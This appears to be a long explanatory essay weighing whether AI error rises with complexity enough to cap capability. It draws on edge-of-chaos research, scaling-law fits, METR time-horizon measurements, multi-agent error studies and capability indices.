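# Whether error growth with complexity limits how capable AI can become

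## The claim that error limits intelligence, and the terms it uses

Artificial neural networks, which are computer programs built from many simple connected units, underlie most current AI. Some researchers think these networks face a natural limit. In their view, a more capable network has to be more complex, a more complex network makes more mistakes, and beyond some level of complexity the extra mistakes cancel the benefit of the extra capability. Beyond that point, more data, money or computer chips would not help.

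The idea comes in several versions. Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024), in *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, propose a critical level of complexity beyond which performance becomes erratic. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes an "accuracy ceiling" for general-purpose systems, where a wider scope often reduces precision unless complexity also rises substantially. *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (2025) raises the possibility that false outputs are "a necessary trade-off for intelligence". These versions do not fit together very well, since added complexity restores precision in the accuracy-ceiling version but, past a critical level, makes performance erratic in Susnjak and colleagues' version.

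Written out in full, the general argument runs:

1. More capability needs more complexity.
2. Error rises with complexity.
3. Past some point, the added error cancels the added capability.
4. No affordable correction prevents this.

Therefore there is a ceiling on how capable such systems can become.

Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. Suppose a small system can attempt 100 jobs and fails at 10% of them, so it finishes 90. A larger system can attempt 200 and fails at 15%, so it finishes 170. Error has risen with complexity, but the larger system is still far more useful unless failures do a lot of harm. If each failure cancels the value of more than four successes, the small system is more useful. Premise 3 therefore depends on both how fast error rises and how much harm an error does, which is very different for a draft that someone will read over and for a bank transfer.

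Premise 4 matters because an error does little harm if someone can easily find and repair it. For example, a programmer whose tests reveal a fault in a piece of code can send the code back for another try before the fault reaches a user.

### Language models, agents and errors

Most of the evidence concerns language models, which are neural networks that read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). A large model has billions of weights, or parameters, which are the strengths of the connections between its units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build these models in stages. During pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. During post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning,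 which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often judge which outputs are good.

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and each token depends on all the tokens before it. A wrong token therefore becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more steps through which an error can spread but also more chances to notice it. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer interface, which plans and acts in a loop with little human supervision.

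An error rate is the share of answers, steps or tasks that a system gets wrong on a set of problems. Any report of an error rate needs to state both the unit and the set. An agent can get nearly all its steps right and still fail most of its tasks if a single wrong step ruins each one. It can also make many mistakes, correct them all and finish every task.

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat hallucinations as a special case of error, the plausible falsehood. They asked a leading open-source model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt. Their example is a request to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", to which one model answered 2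 or 3 in ten trials. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world, as the wrong birthdays did. Other writers define hallucination differently, so two published hallucination rates may measure different things. Among the published definitions that *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects, one includes mathematical and conceptual mistakes of every sort, and another covers plausible output that is false or unrelated to the input.

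Abstention, where a model declines to answer or says it does not know, also complicates counting errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. Such a model would be useless, so a falling error rate is evidence of greater capability only if the share of questions answered has not fallen. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

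### Four things called complexity

The simplest meaning of complexity is model size, since anyone with access to a model can count its parameters. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested the Qwen3 family, whose members share one design and range up to 32 billion parameters. On a general-knowledge test, performance improved consistently with size, and fastest on the hardest questions. If complexity means size, premise 2 is false for that family on that test. Premise 1 is also weaker than it looks, because recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

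METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from that human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. On longer tasks, its predicted error rate is above one half. By this measure, error rises with complexity for any given agent.

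A task's difficulty is separate from its length, since a thousand easy sums take a long time and a short proof can be too hard for almost everyone. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that difficulty for the AI was nearly flat across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The kind of work matters even more. METR (2026) reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because of poor perception, and estimated that one 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

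The fourth meaning is the number of interacting agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four team designs across 260 configurations, keeping tools, prompts and computing budgets the same. The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's, on financial analysis that divides neatly into parts, to 70.0% worse, on planning where each step constrains the next. Teams whose members worked independently, with nobody checking, amplified errors in the agents' working by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator that checked the work. More agents can mean more error, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the designers connect them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also argue that adding agents, even agents meant to verify each other,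 does not automatically improve reliability.

Model size and the number of agents are forms of system complexity, while length and difficulty are forms of task complexity. An argument that starts with one kind and ends with the other is missing a step. For example, someone might argue that more capable models need more parameters, that agents fail more often on longer tasks, and that more capable models will therefore fail more often. Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, because a model with more parameters doesn't necessarily work on longer tasks. The argument would also have to show that larger models are given tasks so much longer that their lower error at each length fails to make up for the difference. That might be true in some workplace, but evidence about parameters or task length can't establish it alone. Hägele and colleagues avoid the confusion by running two kinds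 of comparison, one that holds the model fixed while the reasoning gets longer and one that holds the task fixed while the model gets larger.

### When the mix of tasks changes

The confusion is tempting because error in daily use can rise while models improve. Suppose an old model errs on 10% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones, and a new model errs on 2% and 40%. If people give the new model more hard tasks, so that these make up 60% of its work instead of 10%, the overall error rate rises from 17% to about 25%, even though the new model is better at both kinds of task.

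| | Error on easy tasks | Error on hard tasks | Overall error if 10% are hard | Overall error if 60% are hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 80% | **17%** | 52% |
| New model | 2% | 40% | 5.8% | **24.8%** |

Users would see the figures in bold. The old model's observed error is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%, and the new model's is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 40% = 24.8%. Anyone who plotted only these two numbers would conclude that error grows as models become more advanced. Yet on either mix of work, the new model makes less than half as many errors as the old one. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it does not require extreme numbers. The new model's observed error exceeds the old one's 17% once hard tasks make up more than about 39% of its work. Observed error can also fall while a model gets worse, if its work gets easier.

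Test-makers change the mix too, usually on purpose, because old tests become too easy. METR did so in November 2026 with the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Plain success rates on the old and new suites would not be comparable. Pan and colleagues warn that even the ranking of agents varies with the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulty. A fair test of premise 2 must therefore compare old and new models on the same tasks, or use separate error rates for each level of difficulty.

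### Three things called a ceiling

A hard limit is a level of capability that AI could not exceed with any amount of resources. Proposed hard limits usually come from mathematics. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) summarises one, which is that no model with a finite number of parameters can correctly approximate every computable function, so every model will go wrong on some inputs. This rules out a model that never makes errors, which is a much weaker result than a hard limit on capability. Those inputs might be rare or of no interest to anybody, and a finite human brain presumably has the same limitation.

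Under a cost limit, a higher level of capability is possible, but the cost of reaching it rises too steeply to afford. Coveney and Succi (2025) argue for such a limit using scaling laws, the fitted formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as parameters, data or computation grow. They conclude that raising the reliability of language models to the standard of scientific inquiry is "intractable by any reasonable measure". A cost limit moves when chips get cheaper or someone finds a better training method. Premise 4 concerns only *affordable* correction, so the four premises can establish at most a cost limit. Arguing for a hard limit requires a stronger premise, that no correction would work however much was spent on it.

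A reliability limit is a bound on how often a system succeeds at something it can sometimes do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets, one of general assistance and one of customer service. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it every time, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of new releases. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it has only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times. That may be acceptable for an assistant whose work a person reviews but not for a system that issues refunds unsupervised.

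Rabanser and colleagues also found something close to premise 2 in its model-size sense. Smaller models were often as consistent from run to run as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task. But consistency differs from accuracy, since a model that fails every time is perfectly consistent. Robustness, safety and the match between stated confidence and actual success generally improved with size.

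### The main arguments on each side

The claim that error limits intelligence draws on several unrelated ideas. Susnjak and colleagues appeal to complexity theory and the abrupt changes that complex systems can undergo. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that an autoregressive model runs some risk of going wrong at every token, so its chance of staying correct shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. Theorists have proved that some errors are unavoidable under stated assumptions. Coveney and Succi base their argument on the resources needed to reduce error. *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* links false outputs to prediction under uncertainty, which brains and language models both rely on.

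Opponents of a ceiling can point to measurements in which larger or newer models make fewer errors on the same tasks. They can also point to engineering and biology, where spare copies and constant repair make dependable systems out of undependable parts. Incentives may cause some hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues argue that models would hallucinate less if tests stopped penalising them for declining to answer. A checker, meaning anything that can distinguish a right step or answer from a wrong one, also lets a system discard its mistakes and try again. How widely that last argument applies depends on where good checkers exist. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 results, models kept improving quickly on some tasks but were weaker on work that required judgment. METR also had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

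## The hypothesis of a critical level of complexity

Susnjak and colleagues argue most directly that complexity itself will limit AI. They question whether steady improvement will lead to artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn and apply knowledge about as broadly as a person. They think a more intelligent system should also be more complex inside, and that at some critical point its performance might stop improving or become erratic, as heated water suddenly boils.

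The human brain is extremely complex and usually works. Susnjak and colleagues credit this to biological mechanisms that manage the risks of too much complexity. They think AI systems may lack equivalent mechanisms, and that this may limit how complex, and therefore how intelligent, they can become. They support this with an analogy between brains and artificial networks, and with a computer simulation.

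### The edge of chaos

In neuroscience, criticality concerns how activity spreads. Suppose 100 neurons are active, and each active neuron sets off a certain number of others a moment later. If that number averages 0.9, about 12 neurons are active after 20 rounds. If it averages 1.1, about 670 are. The critical point is an average of exactly 1, where activity tends neither to die out nor to grow out of control. A related measure, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which a tiny difference between two starting states grows or shrinks. It is positive in a chaotic system and negative in an orderly one, and the "edge of chaos" is the region around zero.

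Networks probably work best near this edge. If activity dies out, the input is lost before it reaches the output, and if activity runs away, the network responds in much the same way to everything. Susnjak and colleagues accept this for both brains and artificial networks, and suggest that an AI system could accumulate so much complexity that it crosses this edge.

That step is doubtful, because the critical point in the neuron example depends on how strongly the neurons excite each other. A network can be on either side of that point whether it has a thousand neurons or a billion, and becoming more capable does not in itself move it across.

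Size does matter in one way. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, built simple networks with between 25 and 1,600 neurons per layer and found that wider networks became chaotic at weaker connection strengths. When the width quadrupled, the strength at which chaos began fell by about half. Widening a network without weakening its connections therefore risks runaway activity, but designers have known for years to prevent this by starting wider networks with weaker connections. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) traces the idea in machine learning back to 2001 and describes later work showing that signals travel through deep networks best when the starting weights put them near the boundary between order and chaos.

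Vock and Meisel also measured 80 image-recognition models from the past decade. All 80 were on the chaotic side of the critical point, but the more accurate ones were closer to it, the opposite of what we would expect if greater capability pushed networks into chaos. Measures of closeness explained 32–50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7–20% for measures of size. When developers had retrained the same designs with a better recipe, most of the networks became more accurate and moved closer to the critical point. These are correlations, but Vock and Meisel also ran an experiment in which they penalised networks during training for straying from the critical point, and the networks became better at recognising handwritten digits.

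Language models could behave differently from image models. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) found that training made each layer of the Pythia language models amplify small disturbances more, although the directions that successive layers amplified became less aligned. Farid also warns that Lyapunov exponents describe long-run behaviour, but a signal in a language model passes through only 6 to about 100 layers. The edge of chaos is therefore less sharply defined in these models than in a physical system that runs indefinitely.

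Farid's experiments on writing give a more direct comparison. Temperature controls how often a language model picks a token other than the most likely one. GPT-2 and the Pythia models wrote coherently only within a narrow range of temperatures, repeating themselves below it and writing nonsense above it. Larger models needed a higher temperature to avoid the same kind of repetition, so in this test increasing model size made the output more orderly rather than more chaotic.

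### Whether AI lacks the brain's regulation

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do contain a form of regulation. Their normalisation layers rescale the signal as it passes through the network. According to *Chaos in reason* (2026), Tomihari and colleagues showed that these layers limit instability and push the network towards the edge of chaos. This is much simpler than regulation in the brain, but it is the kind of mechanism Susnjak and colleagues say may be missing.

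Susnjak and colleagues have a stronger argument about systems that keep learning. Most current models have fixed weights once training ends, but a model whose weights kept changing could, the researchers worry, drift past the critical point without anybody noticing. Vock and Meisel similarly found that networks that lost performance while learning continually, or while training on AI-generated data, also lost their critical dynamics. But holding the networks near the critical point reduced the damage, so the problem was correctable, at least in these experiments.

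The evidence on the brain's side of the analogy is also mixed. Müller, Miron and colleagues (2025), in *Critical dynamics predicts cognitive performance*, recorded activity inside the skulls of people with epilepsy over several days, and found that patients whose brains were closer to criticality did better on cognitive tests. But *Emergent critical oscillations in motor cortex of Parkinson's patients* cites studies in which sustained, focused attention moved the brain away from criticality. Tests for criticality may also be unreliable. Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, applied a published set of these tests to two systems that were not critical, and both passed every test.

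Erdi and Ribeiro (2026), in *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, call the hypothesis influential but "continuously debated". However, they describe research that supports Susnjak and colleagues on regulation. In that research, a fixed balance between excitation and inhibition was not enough to keep a network stable. The network also needed feedback, such as neurons that fire less after a burst of activity.

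Even if the brain does sit near a critical point, it can fail by becoming too ordered as well as too chaotic. Susnjak and colleagues give epilepsy as an example of what happens when a brain departs from criticality. But *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness* describes recordings in which seizures locked the brain into repeating cycles, which is too much order.

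### Instability during training

Large networks sometimes become unstable during training. The most visible cases are loss spikes, where the loss, a measure of prediction error, suddenly jumps instead of continuing to fall.

At each step, the training algorithm moves the weights in the direction in which the loss falls, by an amount that depends on the learning rate, η. For a single weight θ with loss ½λθ², λ measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope is λθ, so each step changes θ to (1 − ηλ)θ. If λ is 10 and η is 0.15, each step multiplies θ by −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum but ends up half as far from it. If η is 0.25, each step multiplies θ by −1.5, so the weight moves further from the minimum each time. The boundary between the two outcomes is ηλ = 2.

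In practice, training happens close to this boundary. Farid trained a small transformer and found that the curvature was 5–14% above the supposed limit in several directions, yet training did not break down. In the direction the weights were moving, the curvature was at the limit.

Engineers can reduce the risk by lowering the learning rate. Farid also lists two design changes that help, scaling down each layer's contribution at the start of training and moving the normalisation step within the layer. If a spike still happens, engineers can go back to a saved copy of the weights. These measures take time and computing power, so training instability could contribute to a cost limit. Susnjak and colleagues predict a different kind of instability, though. Training instability arises when training steps are too large for the curvature, so it can't occur after training ends.

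### The simulation

Susnjak and colleagues did not observe a real AI system crossing a critical point. They simulated an imaginary one, whose abilities consist of scores between 0 and 1 on several benchmarks, or standard tests. They define the system's complexity C as the weighted average of these scores:

C(t) = (1/n) Σ wᵢPᵢ(t)

Here Pᵢ(t) is the score on benchmark i at time t, n is the number of benchmarks, and the weights wᵢ were all equal in the simulation. Each score starts at a random value between 0 and 0.7. While C is below 0.8, each score changes by a random amount that is positive on average, and the gains get smaller as the score rises. Once C passes 0.8, the simulation instead changes each score by random noise that averages zero.

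They ran 200 simulations, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 benchmarks. As expected, scores rose steadily until the average reached 0.8 and then fluctuated. They also built a detector that flags a sudden change in how widely the scores vary, and counted a detection as correct if it came within ten time steps of the switch. On new simulations, the detector succeeded 62.8% of the time with 2 benchmarks, 86.4% with 5, 88.2% with 10 and 95.5% with 20.

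The simulation can't show whether complexity limits capability, because it uses the same number for both. This makes the first premise of the general argument, that more capability needs more complexity, true by definition in the simulation. In real systems, one can change without the other, as when post-training improves a model without making it larger.

The instability comes from the update rule. Susnjak and colleagues say that the 0.8 threshold was "an arbitrary marker" and did not come from data. If they had chosen 0.6 or 0.95, the steady improvement would have stopped there. Above the threshold, the average change before any limits apply is zero, so a system can improve only by luck. Scores already at 1 can only fall.

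The noise in their general model grows only slightly with complexity. It is proportional to exp(1 + (C − 0.8)/0.8), and since C can't exceed 1, this factor rises from about 2.7 just above the threshold to about 3.5 at a perfect score. Nearly all the instability therefore appears suddenly at the threshold, where the rule changes. In the runs themselves, the authors gave each benchmark a random noise factor between 0 and 1.

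Systems with more benchmarks were steadier after the switch, because independent fluctuations partly cancel when averaged. With 20 benchmarks, the average should fluctuate only about a third as much as with 2. If we measured complexity by the number of different abilities, which seems at least as natural, this simulation would show complexity making a system more stable. Real abilities probably interact, as the paper acknowledges, but in the update rules it reports, no benchmark directly influences another.

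Susnjak and colleagues also tuned the detector on simulations in which they knew exactly when the switch had happened. They suggest using the method on real benchmarks, but nobody knows of a real system that has passed a critical point, so there is no real case to tune it on. The simulation usefully illustrates what a critical point might look like in benchmark data, but it is not evidence that one exists.

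### A plateau instead of a breakdown

Susnjak and colleagues think it "more probable" that today's language models will level off before they are complex enough to reach a critical point and become unstable. Their reasons have little to do with criticality. They argue that language models learn shortcuts instead of real understanding, that good text is running out, and that steady improvement on a concept takes exponentially more examples of it. They also point out that a language model uses a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the question.

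The last reason is now much weaker. Reasoning models, which OpenAI began releasing two months after the paper's date, can use more computation on a hard question by writing more intermediate steps. The point about examples is really an argument for a cost limit.

### The record since 2024

Taken literally, the 0.8 threshold was already out of date in 2024. In March 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4's scores on seven standard academic tests, and they average about 0.86. But a score of 0.8 means little by itself, since any average depends on which tests are included. A scale that accounts for the tests' difficulty is better for detecting a plateau or growing volatility.

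The research organisation Epoch AI maintains such a scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks. In the scores that accompany its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, OpenAI's models rose from 118.6 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 125.8 for GPT-4 a year later, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 152.0 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. But a June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about four points lower than the March version, although the margins of error overlap. GPT-4.5 also scored five points lower than o1, which had come out two months earlier, but unlike o1, it was not a reasoning model.

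The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the later two years as in the two before. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, three months before Susnjak and colleagues' paper. These figures show no plateau, but they could hide some instability, because an index smooths out swings on individual tests and companies may not release models that turn out badly.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. Progress had continued at a constant rate on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

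The most detailed recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

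This estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, more capable models were speeding up progress, whereas an approaching ceiling should have slowed it.

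The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its direction. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the main grounds for its conclusions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

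Some of the speed-up might also be temporary. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, suggests that Mythos's jump above the earlier trend may have come from unusually heavy training computation, and that Anthropic may tune its models to its internal tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. But he argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they kept improving at the faster rate. He also reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

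None of this refutes Susnjak and colleagues outright, because they don't say how complex a real system would have to be to reach the critical point, so it could always lie further ahead. But faster progress counts against the idea that the models of 2024 were close to it.

Faster progress may also require increasing effort. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers for the company's models to improve twice as fast. Progress also comes from more computing power, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers' labour matter about equally in finding better methods, and the supply of computing power for experiments has not sped up, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because the easiest discoveries come first, Cotra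 puts the speed-up needed by now at roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty.

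## Model size, scaling laws and the cost of lower error

In its simplest sense, premise 2 means that larger networks make more errors than smaller ones. Statisticians once had good reason to expect this. A model with more parameters can fit its training data more closely, but beyond some point it also fits random noise in the data, which is called overfitting. For example, a curve flexible enough to pass through ten noisy measurements will swing wildly between them and predict an eleventh badly. As *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) describes, classical theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, in which error on new data first falls and then rises as a model grows.

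### Double descent

In 2019, Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises until the model is about large enough to fit every training example exactly. Past that size, error falls again, and very large models can outperform smaller ones.

The usual explanation is that a model at the peak has barely enough parameters to fit its training data, so the fit has to bend around the noise. A much larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find one of the simpler ones. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that larger models past the peak can be more compressible, which fits this explanation. The paper also traces the effect to work three decades before 2019 and reproduces it in a linear model, so double descent isn't unique to modern networks.

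The double descent peak seems to matter little for language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that it generally doesn't appear when researchers study how these models scale, possibly because of techniques such as early stopping, where developers end training before the model overfits. Standard pre-training also uses each piece of text only about once, which gives the model little chance to memorise noise.

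### Two formulas for loss

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if p was 1, about 0.7 if p was 0.5, and about 2.3 if p was 0.1. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When the models had plenty of data, a simple formula fitted the results:

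L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Similar formulas held for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and computation (exponent 0.050). Larger models had lower loss throughout, but the gains were small. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,000, times as many parameters. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the law became influential because it held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could predict the performance of an expensive model from cheap ones.

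Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a different formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training. E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which would remain even for an ideal predictor because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody could be sure which word comes after "My sister's name is". Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph and got 1.82, 0.35 and 0.37. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early.

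With an exponent of 0.34, halving the part of the loss due to model size takes about 8 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.34)).

Hoffmann and colleagues did find a U-shaped curve of loss against model size when they held computation fixed. A larger model then has to train on less text, and past some size the lack of training raises the loss more than the extra parameters lower it. But with more computation, the best size is larger and the loss at that size is lower.

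### Why one formula gives 9,000 and the other 8

The main reason is that the halving applies to a different quantity in each formula. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no floor, so its figure of 9,000 is for halving the whole loss, including the part that no model could remove. They acknowledged that the formula could not hold forever, because performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss".

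We can see the effect by using Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients and assuming unlimited data. The loss due to model size is 0.80 at 100 million parameters and 0.36 at a billion. Adding the floor of 1.82 gives total losses of 2.62 and 2.18. Fitting a formula without a floor to those two totals gives an exponent of 0.08, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076, even though the true exponent in this example is 0.35. No increase in model size could halve the total from 2.18 to 1.09, because 1.09 is below the floor.

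Fits to real models show the same bias. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted formulas with and without a floor to the losses of six Pythia models. Leaving out the floor cut the exponent nearly in half and made the fit almost ten times worse. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a formula without a floor underestimated the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50, a large error when total losses are around 2.

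The results also differed partly because Kaplan and colleagues used small models and did not count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up much of a small model. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to simulate training runs at those smaller sizes without counting the embedding parameters, and roughly reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' results.

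### Newer fits

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has problems of its own. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions got worse the further they went beyond the runs used to fit it. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, blame the way the formula adds up size and data separately, as if the benefit of more parameters did not depend on how much text the model sees. They added one exponent, k, to connect the two:

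L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Setting k to 1 gives the older formula. On runs that Videau and colleagues trained themselves, k was 0.31, and the average error in predicting three much larger runs fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

With plentiful data, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(αk), where N is the number of parameters. The combined exponent αk was about 0.23 on the paper's own runs and 0.13 on another team's, so halving that part of the loss takes roughly 20 times as many parameters in the first case and 200 times as many in the second. The estimated floors also dropped, from 1.75 to 1.14 on the paper's own runs and from 0.45 to almost zero on the other team's.

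Videau and colleagues do not conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable. No run was large enough for the loss to level off, so a low floor with a slow decline fits the data about as well as a high floor with a fast decline. The resources needed for further progress are therefore quite uncertain, and Hoffmann and colleagues' factor of 8 may be too optimistic.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) proposes that the design of current networks fixes the exponents. It divides the loss above the floor into three parts. The first is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time. The second is inversely proportional to the network's width, because networks store more features than they have dimensions and the features interfere with each other. The third is inversely proportional to depth, because layers average out each other's errors. The number of parameters grows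 with width squared times depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the size-related loss is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters. If this is right, adding parts to a network reduces error for the same reason that averaging several measurements does, which is the opposite of premise 2. This is still a hypothesis, but the exponent of 1/3 fits three families of models reasonably well.

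| Fit | Resource | Part of the loss | Exponent | Increase needed to halve it | Increase needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Parameters | All | 0.076 | 9,000× | 14 trillion× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Parameters | Due to model size | 0.34 | 8× | 900× |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | Parameters | Above the floor | 0.23 | 20× | 20,000× |
| Videau and colleagues, other team's runs | Parameters | Above the floor | 0.13 | 200× | 50 million× |
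| Kaplan and colleagues | Computation | All | 0.050 | 1 million× | 10²⁰× |
| Liu and Gore | Computation | Above the floor | 1/6 | 64× | 1 million× |

The increases in the table follow from the exponents by arithmetic, and the parameter rows assume that data are plentiful.

### Coveney and Succi's wall

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi compare Kaplan and colleagues' exponents with those of scientific computing. Physicists often simulate a fluid or a material by dividing space into a grid, and the error typically falls with the square of the number of grid points, an exponent of 2. Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling, have an exponent of 1/2. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about 3 times as many grid points, or 100 times as many random samples. Scientists consider Monte Carlo slow, but there is often no alternative for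 systems with very many variables.

For language models, Coveney and Succi use an exponent of 0.1, which they consider optimistic. Cutting error tenfold then takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. For power consumption they use 0.05, which raises the factor to 10²⁰. They also say that if the amount of data doubled every year, the information a model gained from it would double only every ten years.

Coveney and Succi define a true wall as a point where the exponent changes sign and more resources make accuracy worse. Their example is a computer estimating the slope of a curve from two nearby points. Moving the points closer together improves the estimate until the gap is so small that rounding errors take over, and then the estimate gets worse. With more digits of precision, the points can be closer before this happens. Coveney and Succi suspect that language models also have walls but describe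 current scaling as "wall-free, for now". Their argument is therefore mainly about cost, and it supports premise 4 much more than premise 2.

Coveney and Succi offer two explanations for the small exponents, the first of which is nonlinearity. A network that applied only linear functions would turn bell-curve inputs into bell-curve outputs and could learn very little. Nonlinear functions allow other output distributions, and much of a network's learning power depends on this. But complex nonlinear systems often produce fat-tailed distributions, where extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. They calculate that one such distribution, cut off at 100 times its typical width, needs 10,000 times as many samples as a bell curve for the same accuracy. They think models may therefore misjudge rare cases and accumulate errors, especially when trained on AI-generated text.

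They call this "a likely candidate mechanism", and it remains a conjecture. The outputs of the function in their worked example always lie between −1 and 1, so they can't have fat tails. They acknowledge that a distribution can differ from a bell curve without having fat tails, and that the functions in real transformers seem to protect against fat tails.

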